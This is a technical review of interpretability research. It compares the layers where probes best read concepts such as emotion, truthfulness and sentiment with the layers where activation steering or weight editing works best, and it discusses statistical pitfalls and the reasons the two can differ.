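Curves can also be flat well below the ceiling. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model to detect when its responses would diverge. Accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so the peak of 0.866 was barely higher than the accuracy at other layers in that range. In Kazei's smallest dataset, 153 questions about obscure facts, the probe for correct answers peaked at layer 7. But every layer from 1 to 28 scored within one standard deviation of that peak, and Kazei concludes that the peak gives no information about depth.

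When probe accuracy is near its maximum at many layers, testing on harder examples or measuring the probe's robustness can reveal differences between them. To measure robustness, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations until accuracy fell below 60%. Late layers at first seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. But activations in this model grow about eightfold with depth, and when Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations, the ratio fell to about 2. A measure used in place of accuracy can therefore introduce its own depth bias.

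### Four summaries of one curve

Even a clear curve leaves a choice of how to reduce it to one layer. Take an invented 12-layer model whose probe has these scores, each with a standard error of 0.01:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

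The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by how far each layer's score a_l exceeds chance:

Σ l(a_l − 0.5) / Σ (a_l − 0.5)

Four reasonable rules pick four different layers:

| Rule | Value | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.92 | 10 |
| First layer within one standard error of the highest | at least 0.91 | 8 |
| First layer to reach 95% of the highest | at least 0.874 | 5 |
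| Centre of mass | 7.26 | 7 |

The rules give layers at normalised depths from 0.42 to 0.83 on the same data. Choosing the layer with the highest score is the rule most sensitive to small errors when the profile is flat near its peak. The one-standard-error rule treats near-ties as ties and takes the earliest layer, but its result depends on sample size. With four times as many examples, the standard error would halve to 0.005 and the rule would give layer 10. The result of the 95% rule depends on where the scale starts. If only the part of the score above 0.5 counts, the threshold becomes 0.899 and the choice moves from layer 5 to layer 8.

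A depth profile's centre of mass can fall in the middle layers even when the probe does no better there. A flat curve over layers 1 to 12 has its centre at 6.5, and the centre of any broad curve will be nearby. If a profile has an early bump and a late rise, as in the character study, the centre can fall between them, where the probe does worst. The centre of mass summarises how a signal is spread across layers, but it is a poor way to choose where to intervene. For most purposes, it is safer to publish the whole curve and the range of layers that score close to the best.

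### What the probe reads

A more powerful probe can find a concept in an earlier layer. In the negation example with "good" and "not bad", a probe with a hidden layer could succeed one layer earlier than a linear probe. But more powerful probes also need more data. On Hai and Li's datasets of 300 sentences, a small neural network typically scored 1.5 points below the linear probe, and a kernel classifier, another kind of nonlinear probe, scored 6.8 points below.

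Which tokens a probe takes as input may matter more. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe reached 31.85% accuracy at its best layer, while an attention probe, which learns to combine information from many tokens, reached 87.98% at the same layer. The linear profile alone would suggest that the model holds little information about its answer.

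Averaging over tokens (pooling) improves probes for some labels and worsens them for others. With zero demonstrations, Acharya and colleagues' probe for a word's last letter beat the baseline by 0.31 when given the word's final token, but by only 0.18 when given the average of its tokens. For the first letter, averaging was better. Pooling over a whole sentence also gives the probe access to every word from the earliest layer, which probably contributed to Hai and Li's early peaks.

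Probe results also depend on where within a layer the activations are read. Odonnat and Gnassounou (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, took readings at several steps inside each layer. For language, they recommend the second normalisation step, which rescales activations, 60% of the way through the model. This fixed choice captured on average 86% of the improvement available from choosing the best layer and step for each task. In vision, a fixed choice of the final layer's feed-forward activations captured only 42%.

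### Controls for a depth profile

Some controls can show whether a peak in probe accuracy comes from the concept or from a shortcut. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces random-label tasks, which are most useful here when run at every layer. The Stanford NLP post gives an example from ELMo, an older language model. A probe on ELMo's first layer is 0.6 points more accurate at identifying parts of speech than a probe on its second, but its selectivity (accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random-label task) is 5.4 points lower. The first layer is closer to the input, so the probe can more easily recognise individual words there and memorise their labels. The higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the first layer represents grammar better.

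Control labels have to be designed around the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly when patched in. Earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave every position a random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, and in LLaMA 3.1 8B the probes trained on the real labels scored an average of 0.284 AUROC higher than this second control.

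Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on random labels may come partly from the representation, not from the probe alone. This objection matters less when comparing layers. If the probe, data and random labels stay the same, a difference in control accuracy shows that word identity is easier to use at some depths than at others, which is the effect the researcher wants to detect.

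Word-disjoint splits address the problem by keeping every test word out of the training data. In an early trial with about 100 words, Acharya and colleagues probed Qwen3-8B for the most frequent letter in a word. With random splits, accuracy was perfect and peaked at layer 2. When training and test words were separate, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 from always guessing the most common answer. That result was also misleading, because each probe had only about 26 words to learn from. With a 6,000-word vocabulary, again split by word, accuracy was 0.845 against a baseline of 0.256. The trials differed in other ways, so the numbers don't isolate the effect of overlap. Training and test words can also share tokens, such as a common ending, even when the words themselves are different.

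Probing an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, measures how much a probe can extract without anything the model learned. On Reblitz-Richardson's single-word moral dataset, average probe accuracy was 0.586 before training and 0.953 after 36,000 steps. The increase rules out architecture alone as the explanation for the trained model's accuracy. But a classifier that only counted words reached 0.86 on the same dataset, so the probe may be relying on learned word identity rather than moral concepts. The comparison therefore also needs a baseline that uses only the text.

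On the second moral dataset, the probe beat the word counter in a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the changed words. The probe scored 0.848 and the word counter 0.598. But Kazei's probe for correct answers to obscure questions did worse than a classifier given only surface features of the question, such as its length and whether it mentions a year. The probe scored 80.5% at its best layer, and the classifier scored 83.0%.

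## Is the layer that is easiest to read also the best one to change?

To find out whether an edit works best at the read-best layer, a researcher needs a second depth profile, the steering effect S of a single-layer edit at every layer. The obvious comparison is the number of layers between the two peaks, but flat curves can peak far apart by chance. It is often more useful to know how much of the best available effect a researcher keeps by editing at the read-best layer:

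share kept = S(read-best layer) / S(steer-best layer)

If the share is 0.9, following the probe costs a tenth of the effect, whether the peaks are 2 layers apart or 12.

### Emotion in three omni-modal models

Wang and colleagues compared the two curves in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. These are omni-modal models, which feed text, sound and images into a single residual stream. The dataset contains 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 images for each of five emotions: anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness.

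To steer at a layer, they took the difference between the mean activations of emotional and neutral samples, then removed its components along the two directions in which the whole dataset varied most. They added the result to the stream, usually scaled to 12% of the stream's current length, while the model wrote up to 80 tokens in response to a neutral prompt. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the text expressed the target emotion. The steering effect is the average change in that probability.

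| Model | Layers | Read-best layer (depth) | Steer-best layer (depth) | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The probe and the steering effect peak 7, 10 and 9 layers apart. The probe peaks at the later layer in the first two models and at the earlier layer in MiniCPM.

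The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-Omni at each of its 28 layers separately. They used three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, which produced 16,800 texts. Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. At the higher strength, the effect peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). Layer 27, the easiest to read, is in a range where steering hardly changes the output.

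Most of this evidence comes from joy. In a larger test with 150 prompts and edits at four layers, scores from a second judge, GPT-5.5, rose clearly for joy (+0.246) but only by about 0.02 for sadness and anger. The best layer to steer is also approximate. For the three emotions together, it was layer 18 at the lower strength and layer 20 at the higher one.

### Where the 26-fold gap comes from

Wang and colleagues report that, in a separate test of joy on 30 prompts, steering in the middle-to-late layers was about 26 times as strong as steering at the layer that was easiest to read.

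| Layers edited | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 26 is the effect of editing four layers (0.549) divided by the effect of editing layer 27 alone (0.021). Each of the four layers receives a full-strength push. The ratio is also very uncertain because 0.021 is close to zero. If the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, the ratio would be about 4.

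In Wang and colleagues' experiments, moving the edit from layer 27 to layer 18 adds 0.131 to the probability of joy. Editing all four layers instead of layer 18 alone adds another 0.397, three quarters of the total difference. Measured this way, the number of layers matters more than the position. Wang and colleagues argue the opposite because layer 18 alone has about 7 times the effect of layer 27, but that holds only when the effects are compared as ratios. Comparing four layers with one is also questionable because in 8 of the 12 pairs they tested, editing both layers raised the probability of joy by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

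The comparison between layers 18 and 27 is fairer, but it is inconclusive by itself. Both intervals include zero, and if the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.06 to +0.32. Layer 18 also did better in the sweep, which used 100 texts for each layer, emotion and strength, so it is probably better than layer 27 for adding joy in this model. The size of the advantage is much less certain than the figure of 26 suggests.

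### The preregistered criteria

Before comparing the curves, Wang and colleagues decided that reading and steering would count as dissociated if the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across layers was below 0.30, or if the two curves peaked at least 5 layers apart.

All three models met the distance criterion and none met the correlation criterion, which counts as a dissociation under the stated rule. But the correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.55, so steering still tended to work better at layers where probes were more accurate. In a straight-line fit, probe accuracy accounts for 13% to 30% of the variation in steering effect (the square of the correlation), so it is a weak but informative guide in these models.

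The distance criterion does not account for how flat the curves are. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20, the best layer for steering. Peak accuracy was about 0.56, so the remaining 5% is less than 3 percentage points, while the standard error of each accuracy is about 4 points because the test set has only 125 texts. A researcher who chose the first layer to reach 95% of the maximum, instead of the layer with the highest accuracy, would have chosen layer 20 and concluded that the two curves agree perfectly.

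### A probe that crosses modalities

The probe curve also measures how well probes transfer to a different kind of input, whereas researchers normally train and test a probe on the same kind. Wang and colleagues trained one probe on recordings and another on images, tested both on texts, and averaged the two accuracies at each layer.

The transferred probes scored about 0.56, compared with 0.20 for guessing among five emotions. Without transfer, even a simple classifier exceeded 0.90 once the activations had been rescaled and decorrelated. The transfer curve therefore depends on how closely the emotion directions for sound and images match those for text at each layer. A layer where the emotion of a text is perfectly readable can still score badly if the directions for images differ there.

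Measuring transfer makes sense in this study because the steering directions come from the same mixed dataset. But someone choosing a layer for a text model would use an ordinary probe, which might not peak at layer 27. The results show that the layer where emotion transfers best between modalities can be a poor place to steer, but they are weaker evidence about probing within text.

### Is there a band of depth where steering works?

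The best layers for steering in the three models lie between 0.48 and 0.74 of normalised depth, while the best layers for reading range from 0.29 to 1.00. Wang and colleagues call the steering range an architectural invariant and recommend using it to choose layers in other models. Three models are weak evidence for this, since three depths drawn at random would lie at least this close together about one time in six.

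The contrast also depends entirely on MiniCPM. In the other two models, the read-best layers are 0.19 of depth apart and the steer-best layers are 0.26 apart, so the best layer varies more for steering than for reading. Steering also worked worst in MiniCPM. Editing layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together raised joy by 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to +0.122, while the same method raised it by 0.415 in Phi-4. Since editing four layers around layer 19 had no clear effect in MiniCPM, its steering peak at that layer may be mostly noise.

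Results from other models fall outside the band. Panickssery and colleagues' sweep on Llama 2 peaked at a depth of about 0.4. Billa found that the best layers in Gemma-2-2B were at depths between 0.88 and 0.96 for prompts with one-token answers, such as the next day of the week. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital, and reported 88% accuracy from adding one at layer 4 of a 32-layer Llama model. The band may be a sensible first guess for changing the tone of generated text, but the best depth varies with the model and the task.

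### Truthfulness and sentiment in text models

Sadeghi and Becker tested ordinary practice more closely by probing and steering the same concepts in text. They took measurements at ten depths in each of three models. The truthfulness effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one. The share kept, in the last column, is calculated from their figures.

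| Concept | Model | Read-best layer | Steer-best layer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA (32 layers) | 14 | 10 | 73% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen (32 layers) | 16 | 14 | 94% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma (48 layers) | 24 | 21 | 68% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA (32 layers) | 14 | 28 | 75% |
| Sentiment | Qwen (32 layers) | 18 | 28 | 77% |
| Sentiment | Gemma (48 layers) | 21 | 24 | 76% |

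The layer where a probe read the concept best was never the layer where steering had the largest effect, but steering there typically produced about three quarters of that effect. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because the largest effect is the maximum of ten noisy measurements. The distance between the two layers is of little use for predicting how much of the effect is lost. Steering at the probe's best layer produced 75% of the largest effect for sentiment in LLaMA, where the two layers are 14 apart, but only 68% for truthfulness in Gemma, where they are 3 apart.

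Probe results were also useful for ruling out the shallowest layers. At one eighth of the network's depth, probe AUROC was the lowest of the ten depths for both concepts in all three models, and steering was weak or slightly counterproductive. For truthfulness, the steering effect at that depth ranged from −0.016 to +0.063, compared with peaks of 0.455 to 0.600.

Among the better layers, those with similar AUROC could differ greatly in steering effect. In Gemma, AUROC for truthfulness was 0.971 at layer 24 and 0.964 at layer 27, but the steering effect fell from 0.381 to 0.046. If noise in the probe scores had given layer 27 the highest score, the share kept would have been 8% instead of 68%.

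These figures compare layers at equal relative strength, so side effects may differ between layers. Sadeghi and Becker set each layer's side-effect limit to the level that a push of fixed relative size causes there. This allows a fair comparison of directions within a layer. Between layers, a stronger effect may come with more disruption to unrelated text, and using the same limit for every layer might change which one is best.

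### Speech recognition

*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* adds a comparison in which the probe and the outcome measure different things. Speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Probes for sex, age and accent were trained at every layer of three recognisers, and the activations of a group with more errors were then pushed towards those of a group with fewer. The aim was to lower the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript relative to its length.

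For sex in Whisper, steering along the difference of means gave a rank correlation of 0.0041 between a layer's probe accuracy and its best steering benefit. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit at layer 23. Steering along the probe's own direction gave a correlation of −0.29, which is not clearly different from zero.

For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.643, and the peaks were at layers 13 and 12. On a second collection of recordings, steering HuBERT along the probe direction for age gave a correlation of 0.507. The study reports p-values of 0.0014 and 0.011 for these correlations, but the p-values are probably too small, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and are not independent observations. Even so, using the probe to choose a layer in the first setting would have come within one layer of the best.

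The correlation for Whisper may be near zero partly because there was little to fix. Its error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, while HuBERT's error rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points. A small gap cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the gap in HuBERT's second age setting was just 0.59 points and the rankings still agreed.

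Agreement about the layer did not make steering useful. When the study reran the HuBERT age edit at layer 12, the teenagers' error rate fell by 0.44 points from 27.6%. The study retested 22 settings, which it had chosen either because they looked promising or as controls, and the largest reduction in any of them was under 0.7 points.

A layer can also look like a good or a bad place to edit depending on which outcome is measured. In Wav2Vec2, the third recogniser, an edit at layer 4 raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.87%. The edit was almost completely successful by that measure, but it made the transcripts slightly worse and so failed at the task the study had designed it for.

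### An earlier result about editing facts

Researchers studying factual knowledge had already found a gap between locating information and changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layers that carry a fact are the best ones to edit when replacing it. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that the model could complete correctly.

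They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy)

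A value of 1 means that the copied activations fully restore the original probability. Hase and colleagues copied the outputs of feed-forward networks in windows of five layers and took the largest effect across the tokens.

To change a fact, they used ROME, a method that alters the weights of one layer's feed-forward network so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured its success by how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

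rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

They then tested how well tracing predicted this score across all facts and nine choices of layer. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13.

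These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation is probably the difference between the last layer and the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer to the same noisy prompt that tracing uses.

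Causal tracing gives stronger evidence than probing does that the model uses the information at a site. If tracing cannot identify the best layer to edit, there is little reason to assume that a probe can. The study did not test probes, however, and ROME changes weights rather than activations.

More recent work both supports and limits this result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. This is only one example, but it shows why a traced layer can be a poor guide to a permanent edit, which has to work for every wording.

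In some other models, tracing and editing agree well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between the tracing and editing profiles in LLaDA, but only 0.33 in a similar model called Dream. Edits in Dream worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing identified, so the low correlation is less of a practical problem than it might seem. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) also reports that edits were better and more specific in layers with larger tracing effects.

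### When to expect agreement

The layer that is easiest to read is most likely to be near the best one to change when the concept is hard to read in the early layers and becomes clearly easier with depth. Truthfulness follows this pattern in all three text models, and the two layers were never more than 4 apart. Refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is similar. Billa found that steering failed in the first layers, where harmful and harmless requests were harder to separate, and that the correlation between separability and steering effect was 0.945 across the eight layers tested. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also reports good results from choosing layers by a separability score that, unlike accuracy, does not level off.

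Probing and editing are also more likely to rank layers similarly if they concern the same concept in the same kind of input. The omni-modal study departs from this by moving the probe between modalities, and the speech study does so by judging an edit to speaker traits on transcription errors. Yet the HuBERT results show that the rankings can agree even without this match.

The layer with the highest probe accuracy is much less likely to be the best one to edit when accuracy is near its ceiling at many layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but single-layer edits worked best at layer 5. A narrower probe, which read only the direction used for the edit, was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, so it narrowed the choice to the first half of the network without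 identifying layer 5. Billa's trained probe scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and editing at the layer where it scored highest produced 87% of the largest effect for arithmetic, 40% for geography and 1% for sequences.

A signal can also become readable at one layer and start to affect the output at another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects and base their answer on a special summary token. A probe on that token reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the model's answer only in the final layers. In the early layers, patching the tokens of the objects did change the answer, although probes could read little about the total count from them. A low probe score therefore doesn't prove that an edit will fail.

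## Why can reading and changing a concept favour different layers?

A probe's score depends only on the activations at one layer. The effect of an edit at that layer also depends on the edit's direction and size, and on how later layers process it. Each of these factors can make probe scores and edit effects vary differently across layers, though the evidence is much stronger for some factors than for others.

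### Information that later layers do not use

Whatever a layer writes into the residual stream stays there until a later layer overwrites it. Suppose layer 5 writes the sentiment of a review into the stream, and layers 10 to 15 use it to set the tone of the reply. A probe may still read the sentiment at layer 25, but an edit there comes too late to affect layers 10 to 15. The model may never use some of the information in the stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as a reason not to infer causal relevance from probe accuracy, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses the same argument to support testing every readable direction by steering.

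Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for information that a truth probe detects but the model doesn't use. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split its layer-20 activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each lines up with the probe and once by how much a small change in it alters the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features appear in the top 200 of both lists.

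Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13% of statements. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

The probe ranking also ignored how active each feature was, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. Deleting 16 features chosen instead by their contribution to the probe's score, without using the model's output, flipped 17.6% of answers. Many of the "probe-only" features may therefore have had no effect because they were inactive, not because the model doesn't use them. The experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but it is weaker evidence that the model ignores what the probe reads.

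In a broader study, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each activation h, they computed the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the change in every output score for a small change in h, so a push v changes the scores by about Jv. They define the capacity of v as the spread of these changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability. A push that raises all scores equally has zero capacity and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

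The output was sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions at a time (a median of 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions), and these directions changed with the context. A probe can therefore read a concept along a direction that hardly affects the output. The number of effective directions grew with depth, from 8–13 in early layers to 37–97 in late ones. This may be one reason concepts that a probe can read in the first layers are hard to change there.

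### The best direction for classifying is not the best push

A probe needs a direction that separates two groups of texts, whereas an edit should move a text from one group towards the other. These directions are the same only if the variation within each group has a simple shape. If both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with means μ0 and μ1 and the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier is

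w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ1 − μ0)

and the difference of means is μ1 − μ0. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy directions and uses correlations between coordinates to cancel noise.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Coordinate a averages 0 in negative reviews and 2 in positive ones. Coordinate b tracks how formal the text is and averages 0 in both groups. Each has a variance of 1 within a group, and their correlation is 0.8. Then

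μ1 − μ0 = (2, 0)

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

w ∝ (1, −0.8)

The probe gives b a large negative weight even though sentiment does not affect b. When noise raises a, it usually raises b as well, so subtracting part of b removes some of the noise. This increases the AUROC from 0.92 along the difference of means to 0.99 along w. But for changing sentiment, w is the worse direction:

| Push of length 2 | Change in a | Change in b | Change in probe score |
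|---|---|---|---|
| Along the difference of means | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Along the probe direction | 1.56 | −1.25 | 2.56 |

Pushing along w changes sentiment less than the other push does and also changes formality substantially, yet it raises the probe's score more. A researcher who used the same probe to compare the two edits would prefer the wrong one.

The same effect can reverse the ranking of layers. If the averages of a are 2.5 apart in a second layer and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, the best AUROC in that layer is 0.96. The first layer therefore ranks higher by probe AUROC, although the two groups are further apart in the second.

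Real activations have this kind of correlated variation. Wang and colleagues assigned each sample to the emotion with the nearest average activation. They got only 24% to 40% right until they rescaled and decorrelated the activations, as Σ⁻¹ does.

The difference of means often does better than the probe direction in steering tests. Li and colleagues found this for truthfulness in 2023. Shafran and Geva found that, at equal length, the difference of means had 26.4% more capacity than the probe direction. Capacity measures only how far the output moves, not whether it moves towards the concept, so they also tested steering directly. They trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. A probe can thus lose most of its unhelpful directions and remain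 almost as accurate, which is why its accuracy is a poor guide to whether it contains them.

The difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes every average difference between the two sets of texts. If the positive reviews are also longer, the edit will push the model towards longer text as well as praise.

### Edits that fade

Later layers can also cancel an edit. *Stories in Space* gives an example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which read short stories and rated how happy each one was from 0 to 10. The researchers chose layer 9 from probe accuracy, added the weights of the happiness probe there, and used probes at later layers to follow the change. The change was clear at the edited layer but disappeared within a few layers, and the ratings stayed the same. When the researchers edited layers 7 to 14 together, the change lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair,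 in which later layers correct the disturbance.

However, adding a difference of means at a single layer did change the ratings, so the choice of layer cannot be the only reason for the failure. The probe direction was probably part of the problem. Editing a range of layers may also have worked partly because it adds several pushes instead of one, which makes the total edit stronger.

An edit can keep its effect even when its signal fades in probes at later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that make two models better at mathematics. They trained one vector per layer, each in a separate run with the rest of the model frozen. They then added a vector at one layer and recorded how it changed the activations at every later layer.

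In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by the edit pointed in almost the same direction for all tokens one layer later, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean change. It drifted in later layers but kept a common direction across tokens, with a similarity that never fell below 0.3. It soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those layers, so measuring only along those vectors would suggest that the edit had vanished, although it was still improving the model's answers. In the story experiment, the ratings did not change either, so the effect had actually been lost.

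### Pointing at the right words

Near the end of the network, few layers remain to cancel an edit or turn it into something useful, so a late edit works only if it directly makes suitable output tokens more likely.

Billa makes this idea precise. Let C(x) be the result of normalising a vector x and multiplying it by the output matrix W, as the model does after its last layer. For an activation h and an added direction d, he proposes

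C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

If C(d) gives a high score to "Paris", adding d should make "Paris" more likely. The multiplication by W is exactly linear, since W(h + d) = Wh + Wd, but the normalisation is not. The models he steered divide each vector by its root mean square, written rms, before multiplying every coordinate by a fixed weight. Putting this into the definition of C gives an exact version:

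C(h + d) = (rms(h) / rms(h + d)) × C(h) + (rms(d) / rms(h + d)) × C(d)

Suppose d is perpendicular to h and a tenth as long. The factors are then 0.995 and 0.0995, so the simple formula overstates d's contribution about tenfold. The formula still gives the correct order in which d favours the tokens.

The larger error arises because C(d) leaves out how the edit changes what later layers add. The approximation is therefore best at the last layer and gets less reliable the earlier the edit.

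In three models, the score that C(d) gives the target token correlated with the steering effect across concepts, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.84. In Gemma-2-2B, the direction separating Europe from Asia ranked the target token third in a vocabulary of about 256,000, and steering raised its probability by 0.198. The direction separating even from odd numbers ranked its target below more than 13,000 other tokens, and steering raised its probability by 0.006. But a high rank does not always produce a large effect. The direction separating singular from plural ranked its target first, and steering raised its probability by only 0.05.

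Output alignment can explain why steering in the early layers had no effect in Billa's tests, even though his trained probe was more than 93% accurate there. In another test, he steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 13 of 26 did not change the continuation of "Big Ben is located in", but steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in the heart of Paris.

Shafran and Geva's analysis includes the later layers by using the Jacobian in place of C. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. For a small push v, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

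σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

where σ_p and Corr_p are the standard deviation and correlation across the vocabulary, weighted by p. The first factor is capacity. The third, alignment, is positive when the push favours the concept's tokens and negative when it favours others.

The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's total probability before the edit. Responsiveness is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but only 0.03 when q is 0.001, so the same push has about 16 times the effect in the first case. But q is the same whichever layer the researcher edits, because it comes from the unedited output. So for small pushes on the same prompt, differences between layers must come from capacity and alignment.

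A last-layer edit can work by making the model more likely to start its answer with a particular word. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained mainly made "To" more likely as the first word. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unedited model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", and the vector helped much less.

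A last-layer edit is also limited because it changes the scores for the current token but none of the activations that later tokens attend to. It can therefore affect the rest of the text only through the words it causes the model to choose. That may be enough for a one-word answer, the only kind in Billa's main tests. Keeping a whole paragraph joyful is harder because the same fixed vector has to favour suitable words at every position.

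Wang and colleagues explain the failure of their last-layer edits differently. Using the logit lens on Qwen2.5-Omni, they found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the 50 most likely tokens at layer 23. Probe accuracy was close to its peak by layer 20, and steering was strongest around layer 19. They conclude that steering works after the emotion is settled but before the wording is, and that the wording is fixed by the last layer.

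The timing is suggestive but imprecise. They had predicted that the steering peak would be within four layers of layer 23, and layer 19 only just meets that limit. At the lower strength, the peak was at layer 18, which falls outside it. Commitment also cannot prevent a last-layer edit from working, because any vector added there still changes the output scores unless the output matrix maps it to zero. More likely, the emotion direction at the last layer raised the scores of unhelpful words or was too weak.

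### The same push is a different dose at each layer

The residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so adding a vector of fixed length changes it proportionally less in later layers. With the eightfold growth that Reblitz-Richardson measured, a vector that changes the stream by 25% at the start changes it by 3% at the end. Each layer normalises the stream before computing from it, so the relative change usually matters more than the absolute one. A sweep across layers that uses a fixed length therefore favours early layers.

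Scaling each push to the stream's current length, as Wang and colleagues do, corrects for this and can reverse a ranking. Suppose that the effect of an edit is proportional to its length in these two layers:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 50 | 200 |
| Effect per unit of push | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Effect of a push of length 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Effect of a push of 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

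Layer A is better at a fixed length, and layer B is better at a fixed percentage. Both results are correct because they compare the layers on different terms.

Steering with the raw difference of means also varies the dose, because the vector's length depends on the concept and the layer. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, Billa found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the vector's length and how much steering disrupted unrelated text.

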